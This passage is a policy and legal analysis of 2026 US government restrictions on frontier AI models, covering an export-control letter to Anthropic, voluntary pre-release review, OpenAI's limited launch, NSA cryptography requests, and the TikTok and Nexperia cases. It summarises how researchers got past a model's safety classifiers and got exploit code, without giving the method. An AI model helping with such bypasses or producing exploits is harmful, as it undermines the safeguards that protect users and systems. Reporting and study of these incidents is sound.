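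Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow bypass that turned up "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable had in one case also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first statement had not mentioned this code.

Both sides agree that someone got past the safeguards and that Anthropic would not withdraw the model on request. Sacks's claim that the company could have fixed the flaw instead is less convincing. Anthropic later spent up to two weeks training a filter against the bypass, so if its source is right about the 90-minute deadline, it could only have switched the models off in that time.

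The seriousness of the bypass matters more, and Anthropic published some evidence about it. When it gave the same tasks to weaker models, several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence officers denies them very little.

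But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. An attacker might use the same bypass to get something worse. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests and replies. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a bypass that gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. The company responds that Amazon's technique got only that far. This is plausible, but an outsider would need to see Amazon's report to check it.

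Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and he named CAISI as the body that does such work (S&P Global (2026)). The two statements are compatible if CAISI thought the model was dangerous but its safeguards were good. In that case, the government needed another reason to think the safeguards would fail.

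One possible reason for the order is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions reporting of this fear, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic says that officials never raised the issue. The fear would explain why the order covered Mythos, which Amazon's findings do not. A way round Fable's filters is no reason to take Mythos from vetted partners who already had a version with fewer filters. However, the government relaxed the order in a way that fits a concern about the bypass. It released Mythos to a fixed list of organisations first, and Fable only after Anthropic had a new filter.

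Another suspicion was that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic again. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. However, the government lifted the order within three weeks, and in late June OpenAI also limited the release of new models at the government's request. Past hostility may still have made officials willing to spend less time on talks.

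Hoefer identifies a policy choice behind the factual dispute. A government can restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do more than existing tools allow, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, regardless of what other tools can do. Anthropic's tests of weaker models matter only under the first approach. Hoefer thinks the second deserves more credit than its critics give it, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But nearly every leading model has some dangerous ability, so a government that applied the second approach consistently would have to restrict nearly all of them. Commerce restricted two models from one company and did not publish the standard it used.

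### Security professionals and Congress

On 14 June a group of cybersecurity specialists asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, and more than 100 people signed its open letter, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders are "bound by policy" and attackers are not.

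That argument is strong for Mythos, whose users were vetted defenders looking for flaws in their own systems, but weaker for Fable, which anyone could use, including attackers. Although many security companies depend on such models commercially, they may still be right about who lost access.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide.

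At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but for "is informed" letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

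Anthropic complained that the order came without a transparent process set out in law, but it did not object to the government having such a power. Amodei had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model on the basis of an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

### Two provisions, each too narrow alone

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review. The letter relies on a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). Some secondary accounts cite 10 U.S.C. § 3252 instead, but that is one of the procurement laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic and does not concern exports.

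Section 744.22, the military-intelligence rule, applies only to listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the fear of military-intelligence use. But the letter did not specify which military-intelligence use was of concern, and it required a licence for foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including citizens of unlisted countries such as Canada.

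The government's best reply is that the regulation also covers diversion. Chinese intelligence could open an account through a front company in Toronto, and Anthropic would struggle to notice. But someone could divert almost any product through almost any country, so if that possibility were enough, the regulation's list of countries would have no effect. The order also did not restrict Americans, although an American citizen could pass the model's answers to a foreign service too.

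Section 4817(b)(1), which has no such list of countries, lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, including through a notice to a single company. But the government must first identify the technology through a process that involves several departments and public notice. The House members asked whether Commerce had done this before it treated the two models as emerging technology.

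Kessler's testimony does not settle their question. He was describing how BIS issues "is informed" letters, and he may be right that § 744.22 lets it do so without consulting other departments. But the process in § 4817 concerns which technologies the government may control at all. Section 744.22 let Commerce act quickly against a few countries, while § 4817 let it act against the whole world after a longer procedure. By citing both, Commerce claimed it could act quickly against the whole world.

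Earlier practice also offers little support. BIS had used such letters mainly to stop sales to particular buyers, especially of chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of its effect on business in the United States.

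### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even a valid licence requirement covers only exports, re-exports and transfers. In line with the regulations, the letter forbids Anthropic to send the models out of the United States or to "release" them to a foreign person inside it. When a user types a question into Fable, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back an answer. Whether the order was lawful depends largely on what, if anything, Anthropic exports in that exchange.

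Rozenshtein points out that the weights are the most natural thing to control, because anyone who has them can run the model. But users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The company might need some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce seems to have recognised this by 26 June, when it exempted foreign employees for Mythos.

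Even the weights are hard to classify under export law, which defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the drawings for a missile engine. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not specify which item Fable and Mythos are technology for. The word "models" in the regulations' definition of technology cannot have meant AI models of this kind, because it has been there since at least 1996. The government could instead call the weights software, but they would then resemble object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover.

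**Cloud computing.** BIS's past treatment of cloud services is a large obstacle for the government. Its advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 put such services outside export law. Mayer Brown counts a third such opinion from 2011, and all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access.

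The government can argue that legislators often pass bills to remove doubt, and that a vote in one chamber does not change existing law. It can also distinguish a chatbot from a rented server. Someone who rents a server brings a program and gets back its results, while someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer that draws on abilities Anthropic built. This difference is real, and it is a reason to examine what the answers contain, but it does not make an answer a copy of the model.

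**Object code and distillation.** The government could also rely on distillation, the copying of a model's ability by training on its answers. Anthropic has made this argument easier by often accusing Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review answers with the comparison to object code, which engineers can also turn back into source code. It also cites BIS's 2016 statement that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

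The comparison is good, but it helps only people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. The better objection for the programmer in Toronto is that Anthropic sends an answer to Canada while the model stays on a server, usually in the United States.

Distillation is in one respect even further from a release than reconstructing source code. An engineer who reconstructs source code ends up with something close to the original program, whereas distillation takes a very large number of questions and produces a different model with only part of the original's ability. A single answer conveys almost none of that ability. The distillation argument could justify limits on bulk use, or on customers who seem likely to copy the model, but it is a poor reason to forbid a lawyer in Montreal to ask one question.

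Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids the problem of release. An answer that explains how to build or use a controlled hacking tool might itself be "technology", and Anthropic plainly sends answers to users. This seems to be the government's most promising argument, since it would treat an AI model like an engineer who emails controlled instructions abroad.

This theory would still not justify the order Commerce wrote. The letter names the two models but does not specify any kind of answer, or which controlled items the answers would help someone build. Most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with hacking. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and that depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. The regulations also exclude published information, so an answer that repeats a publicly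 known vulnerability may not be controlled. If Anthropic's tests are right, the same theory would also apply to many weaker models that Commerce did not restrict.

Harvard Law Review identifies another possible defence in the exclusion of published software. Fable's weights were secret, so the software was not published in the ordinary sense. But if the government argues that answering a prompt releases the model, Anthropic could reply that it had been releasing Fable to the general public since 9 June and had therefore published it.

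The Berman Amendment's protection for "informational materials" applies only to sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), so the amendment offered no direct defense against its letter. It would matter if the government tried to reissue the order as a sanction, though the existing emergency order on information technology would be a poor basis for one because it was designed to keep foreign products out of the United States.

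A free-speech objection applies whichever statute the government uses. The theory that a model's answers are technology comes closest to a restriction on speech, since it controls information because of its content. A rule limited to working attack tools would be easier to defend constitutionally than one covering answers to anything a foreigner might ask.

Commerce had a more orthodox option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features that worry it and place models with those features in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Other developers would then know which models were controlled. BIS would still have to explain how ordinary use of a hosted model amounts to an export, but no longer in a private letter to one company.

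### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software built on Anthropic's models that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal district court in Washington to strike down the order, and said it would also seek a temporary block (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

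Because Congress exempted export controls from ordinary judicial review, Legion had to argue that Commerce had used powers it did not have. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed in its complaint that the order exceeded the authority granted by ECRA and IEEPA. It also raised the objection about informational materials, presumably to stop the government from relying on sanctions law instead.

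The court never ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

Courts normally dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, though they can make an exception for short-lived orders that the government is likely to repeat. Legion might have argued for that exception, but it already had its model back and would have been paying lawyers only to establish a principle. No judge has therefore ruled on Commerce's theory that using a model is an export, and Commerce can still rely on it.

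### What Anthropic agreed to

The second letter, of 26 June, mentions a promise by Anthropic to cooperate with officials on standards for the two models and on how it releases them, but gives no details, according to Axios. Anthropic set out a fuller list on the day Commerce lifted the controls:

- It trained a new classifier, with the government's help, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases.
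- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. Its own technical staff will help them.
- It will quickly investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse and tell the government about them. It will also share the new safeguards for testing, provide its threat reports before publication, and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
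- It will create teams for joint research on AI security and set aside computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic finished the classifier before the controls ended. The other items are promises, which the company says combine work it was already doing with new proposals. For nearly two years, for example, it had been giving government partners models to test. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the package resulted from the order and how much Anthropic would have offered anyway. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives one reason for the company to settle. It was preparing to list its shares, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

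The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made Fable less useful for some customers. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers had shown, the classifier inconveniences honest programmers for a small gain in security.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating bypasses. The proposed scale would score each bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. If the scale had existed on 12 June, officials might have scored the discovery differently, but they and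 the company would at least have had a specific disagreement to discuss.

None of the promises is a published licence condition, and Commerce can send another letter if it thinks Anthropic has broken them. Kessler made the same point about the whole industry at the July hearing. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer join the voluntary pre-release review that President Trump had ordered on 2 June, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

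## Voluntary review and informal requests to AI laboratories

After the June letter to Anthropic, every American AI developer knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an afternoon. Officials with that power can often get what they want by asking. A company that receives a request will weigh the harm of complying against the harm of the order that might follow a refusal. Suppose it expects compliance to delay a product by two weeks and an order to block it for two months. It then does better to comply if it puts the chance of an order above about one in four.

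Companies also have other reasons to agree. The government may be a large customer, officials may know of a danger that the company does not, or the company may find the request sensible. Outsiders usually see only that the company complied, so they cannot easily tell how much the threat mattered.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump set up a formal channel for voluntary cooperation on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, he had abandoned a draft in May that would have given the government 90 days with new models, and the final version allows up to 30.

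The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model first.

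The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order does not specify how long the partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that follows the whole procedure could therefore wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model to the public.

A model is covered if its "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold on classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The AI Diffusion Rule had instead used training compute, which a developer can work out before training starts. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but a developer cannot run classified ones itself. WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm publication, says the order also sets no deadline for the government to respond and no standard for designating a model, so a developer has little basis for challenging the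 result.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But it preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the export powers that Commerce used against Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer therefore calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'". The firm also points out that Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and received the letter anyway, so cooperating does not protect a developer from such a letter.

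### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first company to go through something like this review, before the framework existed. It had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when chief executive Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that only a small group of partners would get it at first. According to The Information, he said the government had asked for this and that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

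The request came from two White House offices, one headed by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a memo to employees reported by Quartz (2026), Altman said officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred a different kind of release.

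| | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model needs review | NSA director, using a classified test | Two White House offices asked for limits before the framework existed |
| Government access before partners get the model | Up to 30 days | About a month |
| Who chooses the first users | Developer and government together | Government approved each customer |
| Time from partners to the public | Not specified | 13 days |

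The public evidence about the model's danger comes from OpenAI. The company told Fortune (2026) that Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, did not reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had also spent 700,000 chip-hours attacking its own system to find weaknesses, roughly what a thousand chips can do in a month, and planned two more weeks of human testing. The government published no results of its own. Officials may have found something that OpenAI missed or wanted a wider safety margin.

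Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the models to the public two days later (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official disputed that the administration had given a "green light", saying OpenAI did not need one. The executive order did not require approval, but OpenAI had still kept the model from the public while officials tested it and approved its first customers.

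The two-week delay probably did OpenAI little harm, since the company said it still had two weeks of testing to do. Anthropic's models were restricted for only five days longer, but its customers lost tools they were already using, while OpenAI's customers waited for a new one. Altman's decision to comply looks sensible even if he thought the request was unnecessary.

### The framework since August

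The administration finished the framework roughly on time. On 3 August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported the invitation to developers, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the text was final. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published it. The government can reasonably keep its hacking tests secret, because a published test would help attackers and let developers train their models to score well. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Business customers and smaller developers need to know how long a review can take and who may use a model in the meantime.

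At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. The four-point commitment focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the result as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Officials can still hold a company to a promise of this kind. On 5 December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the president's task force on advanced AI, said it was critical that AI companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord".

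The government may be doing more than these documents show. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It says the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". It does not name the models, so some may be the ones already known from June. If officials have rejected others, they are running something close to the licensing system that the executive order says it does not authorise.

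### The request to pause cryptography research

The second known request concerned research rather than a product. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and reported them to the government. According to VandeHei, Google also told officials of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

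The NSA made part of this public on 2 December, when it said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). It urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

The next day, The New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed the request (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear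 whether all the companies agreed.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

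The companies defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited an article the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published the day before. They did not announce a pause or mention that anyone had asked for one.

The NSA responded on 8 December that it was not slowing AI (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). This does not quite deny the request, because an agency can ask two companies to pause one line of research without slowing AI in general. The NSA did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

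### Goldwasser's argument

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, since their operators need time to repair them, but opposes slowing the research itself. The reported request combined the two. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the theoretical foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as disclosed in the article.

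People trust an encryption method because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed. If they stop trying, the method is no safer, and its users know less about how safe it is. Goldwasser adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies pause this research, a foreign intelligence service may find a weakness and tell no one.

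The events of December support her view. The NSA could issue its warning when it did because the companies had done the research. Anthropic and OpenAI also rescheduled the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

But the risk of theft remains a partial objection to Goldwasser's argument. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work and build on it. Pausing the research would limit what could be stolen, and the work becomes more valuable to a thief with each step from a theoretical weakness to a working attack. A short pause could be worthwhile if the companies' security was poor and they had already found enough to justify the warning. The case for a long pause is much weaker, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years and rivals would keep working in the meantime.

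### What informality gains and what it avoids

VandeHei, despite his remark about secret regulation, concludes that the government's handling of the encryption problem "seems like smart, proactive thinking". There is a good case for that view. Every hostile intelligence service would have learned where to look from a published order to stop work on a particular cipher. A private request also lets officials adjust as they learn more. In the GPT-5.6 case, they widened access from 20 approved companies to the general public in less than two weeks, without drafting, amending or repealing a rule.

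Secrecy also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that in the week before the joint statement, officials and companies issued warnings and reassurances that even security experts struggled to reconcile, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The government and the companies coordinated their statements on 5 December partly to avoid a repeat.

The need for secrecy is also much weaker for GPT-5.6. Journalists reported that request within a day of Altman's announcement to staff, and publishing the criteria for choosing the first 20 customers would not have helped a hacker. Those customers gained a commercial advantage over competitors, who had no way to apply and were given no reason they could appeal against. Other developers also cannot tell whether officials would treat their models the same way.

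A request can also obtain something that the government may have no power to order. Export law restricts sharing controlled technology with foreigners, including foreign employees, but it does not let Commerce stop Americans from doing mathematical research in California. The Defense Production Act is meant to secure supplies, not to stop research. The government could ask for the reported pause without citing any law. If it had tried to order the pause, it would have had trouble finding a law that allowed it, and it would have faced a serious free-speech challenge if it had also banned publication.

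Courts can do little about informal requests unless a company complains. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows lawsuits only against final decisions with legal consequences, and a request has none. Executive Order 14409 also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government.

The First Amendment gives AI laboratories some protection against informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a system in which a Rhode Island commission "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. A laboratory that stopped publishing research under such a threat could rely on both cases, but one that delayed a product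 would find that harder because no court has settled whether releasing an AI model is speech.

Customers would struggle even to get a court to hear their case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs accused the government of pressing social media companies to remove posts. They lost because they could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the harm they feared. A software firm left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have the same problem, since OpenAI could say it had wanted more testing anyway.

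Another reason for some outside check is that the NSA both defends American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it can gain from learning of a weakness before anyone else does. If the companies left all further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA, few people outside the agency would know what it had learned or how long it had waited to warn the public. The NSA's public call to upgrade is evidence that it did not want to keep these weaknesses to itself, but the next discovery may be more useful to its code-breakers.

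The government could keep its tests and findings classified but publish the procedure: who may make a request, how long it lasts, how officials choose the first users and which congressional committee they notify. On the day Commerce lifted the June controls, Anthropic made a similar proposal for "a durable, transparent process" written into regulation and applied equally to all leading developers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in binding its rivals to the same rules, though any developer that had been singled out would have the same interest.

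## Governments taking ownership or control: TikTok, Nexperia and Intel

In the cases so far, governments told companies what they could sell and to whom, but left their owners and managers in place. In 2025 and 2026 some governments also intervened in who owned or controlled companies. The United States made the Chinese company ByteDance give up most of TikTok's American business and took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Dutch government gave itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. By the summer of 2026 President Trump was also talking about the government owning shares in AI developers.

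### The TikTok law and the Supreme Court

ByteDance, which develops AI models in Beijing, created TikTok, a video app that about 170 million Americans use. TikTok's algorithm learns from what each user watches and picks the next video. American officials feared that the Chinese government could demand users' data from ByteDance, or secretly have the algorithm promote some videos and suppress others.

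After judges blocked Trump's 2020 orders, ByteDance spent two years negotiating safeguards with the Biden administration, which found them inadequate. Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. From 19 January 2025, the act barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user, unless ByteDance made a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that no foreign adversary still controlled the app and that the American business would have no "operational relationship" with ByteDance. This second condition ruled out any cooperation on running the algorithm and any agreement to share data.

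TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before it took effect. The justices accepted that closing the app would burden its users' speech. A law aimed at what people say must pass the strictest test and usually fails, but this law's purpose of stopping China from collecting Americans' data had nothing to do with what anyone said on TikTok. The justices therefore applied a milder test, which required the law to serve an important interest without burdening speech substantially more than necessary.

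TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because the Chinese government had better ways to spy. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction that China might demand it, citing the country's long record of gathering data on Americans.

The fear of secret manipulation was harder to defend as a reason for the law, because it concerns what users see. The justices avoided ruling on it by finding that Congress would have passed the law just to protect the data. Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad the Court had not endorsed the manipulation argument, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court also warned that a law against any other speaker would have to be examined separately.

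### A year without enforcement

The Act let the president delay it once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Trump instead suspended enforcement by executive order on his first day in office and extended the suspension three times, to 16 December 2025. *Executive Order 14352* (Trump, 2025) then approved a planned sale on 25 September and ruled out enforcement for the next 120 days, so the law went unenforced for just over a year.

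Apple, Google and Oracle, which distributed or hosted TikTok, had good reason to want more than a promise, because the penalty for serving its 170 million users could in theory reach $850 billion and a later administration might have tried to collect it. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to the companies that they had broken no law, because the Act did not override the president's constitutional powers over national security and foreign affairs.

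Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, calls this a radical theory under which a president can nullify Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever they are inconvenient. His objection is hard to answer. Congress had considered how much delay to allow and settled on 90 days. Presidents have some discretion over which violations to pursue, but declining to pursue one does not make it legal.

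### Beijing's veto over the algorithm

ByteDance developed TikTok's algorithm in China and maintains it there. China's export restriction of August 2020 covers technology for "personalized information recommendation services", according to the law firm White & Case. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) denied that the restriction was aimed at anyone. But Caixin Global (2020) reported within days that a TikTok sale might now need Beijing's permission, citing an expert quoted by the state news agency.

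The control works because a buyer needs the source code for TikTok's algorithm, which makes the app worth buying. If ByteDance sends that code to an owner in California, it exports the technology from China and needs a Chinese licence, which Beijing could refuse. Without the code, the buyer gets a well-known brand and many users but has to build a new system for choosing their videos.

China appears to have used this power in April 2025, when a nearly agreed sale collapsed after Trump raised tariffs. Trump said China had changed its position because of the tariffs. At talks in Madrid that September, the two governments agreed on a licence instead of an outright transfer. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the deal would cover "the license for use of the algorithm" and that Beijing would review the technology export, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster.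 Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, cites an investor who told the Financial Times that a licensing deal was Beijing's bottom line.

However, Beijing could not make Washington keep TikTok open, and its veto would have given it little leverage over a president who was willing to let the app close. Trump needed Beijing's approval because he wanted the app to keep running.

### The joint venture

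The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a press release from one of the new owners, gives most of the shareholdings:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| Silver Lake, an American private-equity firm | 15% |
| Oracle, an American software and cloud company | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm | 15% |
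| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Other investors | 35.1% |

ByteDance's share is just below 20 per cent, the level at which the Act treats a company as under foreign control. Silver Lake and Oracle together hold only 30 per cent, so the American majority depends on the smaller investors. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were due to get nearly a third of the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). One is an affiliate of Susquehanna, an American trading firm that the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists among ByteDance's backers.

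The joint venture stores American users' data in Oracle's cloud, retrains the algorithm on that data and decides which content to remove. Its seven directors include Shou Chew, who still runs TikTok worldwide. TikTok's global business still handles advertising, online shopping and the links between the American app and the rest of the world. Some American employees stayed with a ByteDance-owned company, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*.

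Whether this meets the Act's second condition depends largely on the algorithm. ByteDance still owns the intellectual property and licenses a copy to the joint venture, according to Legis1's summary of an analysis by Congress's research service. Trump found that the deal qualified because the new company would control how the algorithm runs and American "security partners" would monitor it. That reading is reasonable if ByteDance handed over one copy and had no further involvement. If it also supplies updates or engineers, the two companies are cooperating on the algorithm, which the Act forbids.

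Outsiders cannot tell which is true, because neither side has published the licence. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the day after closing whether the deal kept China from influencing the algorithm (Shepardson (2026), in *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*). Four months later, the Democratic senator Ed Markey wrote to the venture's president, complaining that it had "disclosed little information" about its safeguards (Markey (2026)).

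The safeguards largely follow "Project Texas", ByteDance's earlier offer to store American data in the United States with Oracle's help and let officials inspect its code (Fortune, 2026). The main change is the ownership. The new owners have less reason than ByteDance to obey a demand from Beijing, but they depend on the same kind of monitoring to find out what the licensed code does.

The administration has treated the matter as closed. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied. That ban covers apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance, and the office read "owned" to mean a controlling stake. It relied on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for the facts about the safeguards. Vought (2026) lifted the ban in August with *Rescission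 of M-23-13*.

Investors in TikTok's competitors sued in March 2026. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), their lawyers argue that Trump's extensions were illegal and that the deal still lets ByteDance take Americans' data. They also want to add a whistleblower to the case.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents. Carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe, but it sent about 70 per cent of its output to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, to be cut and packaged.

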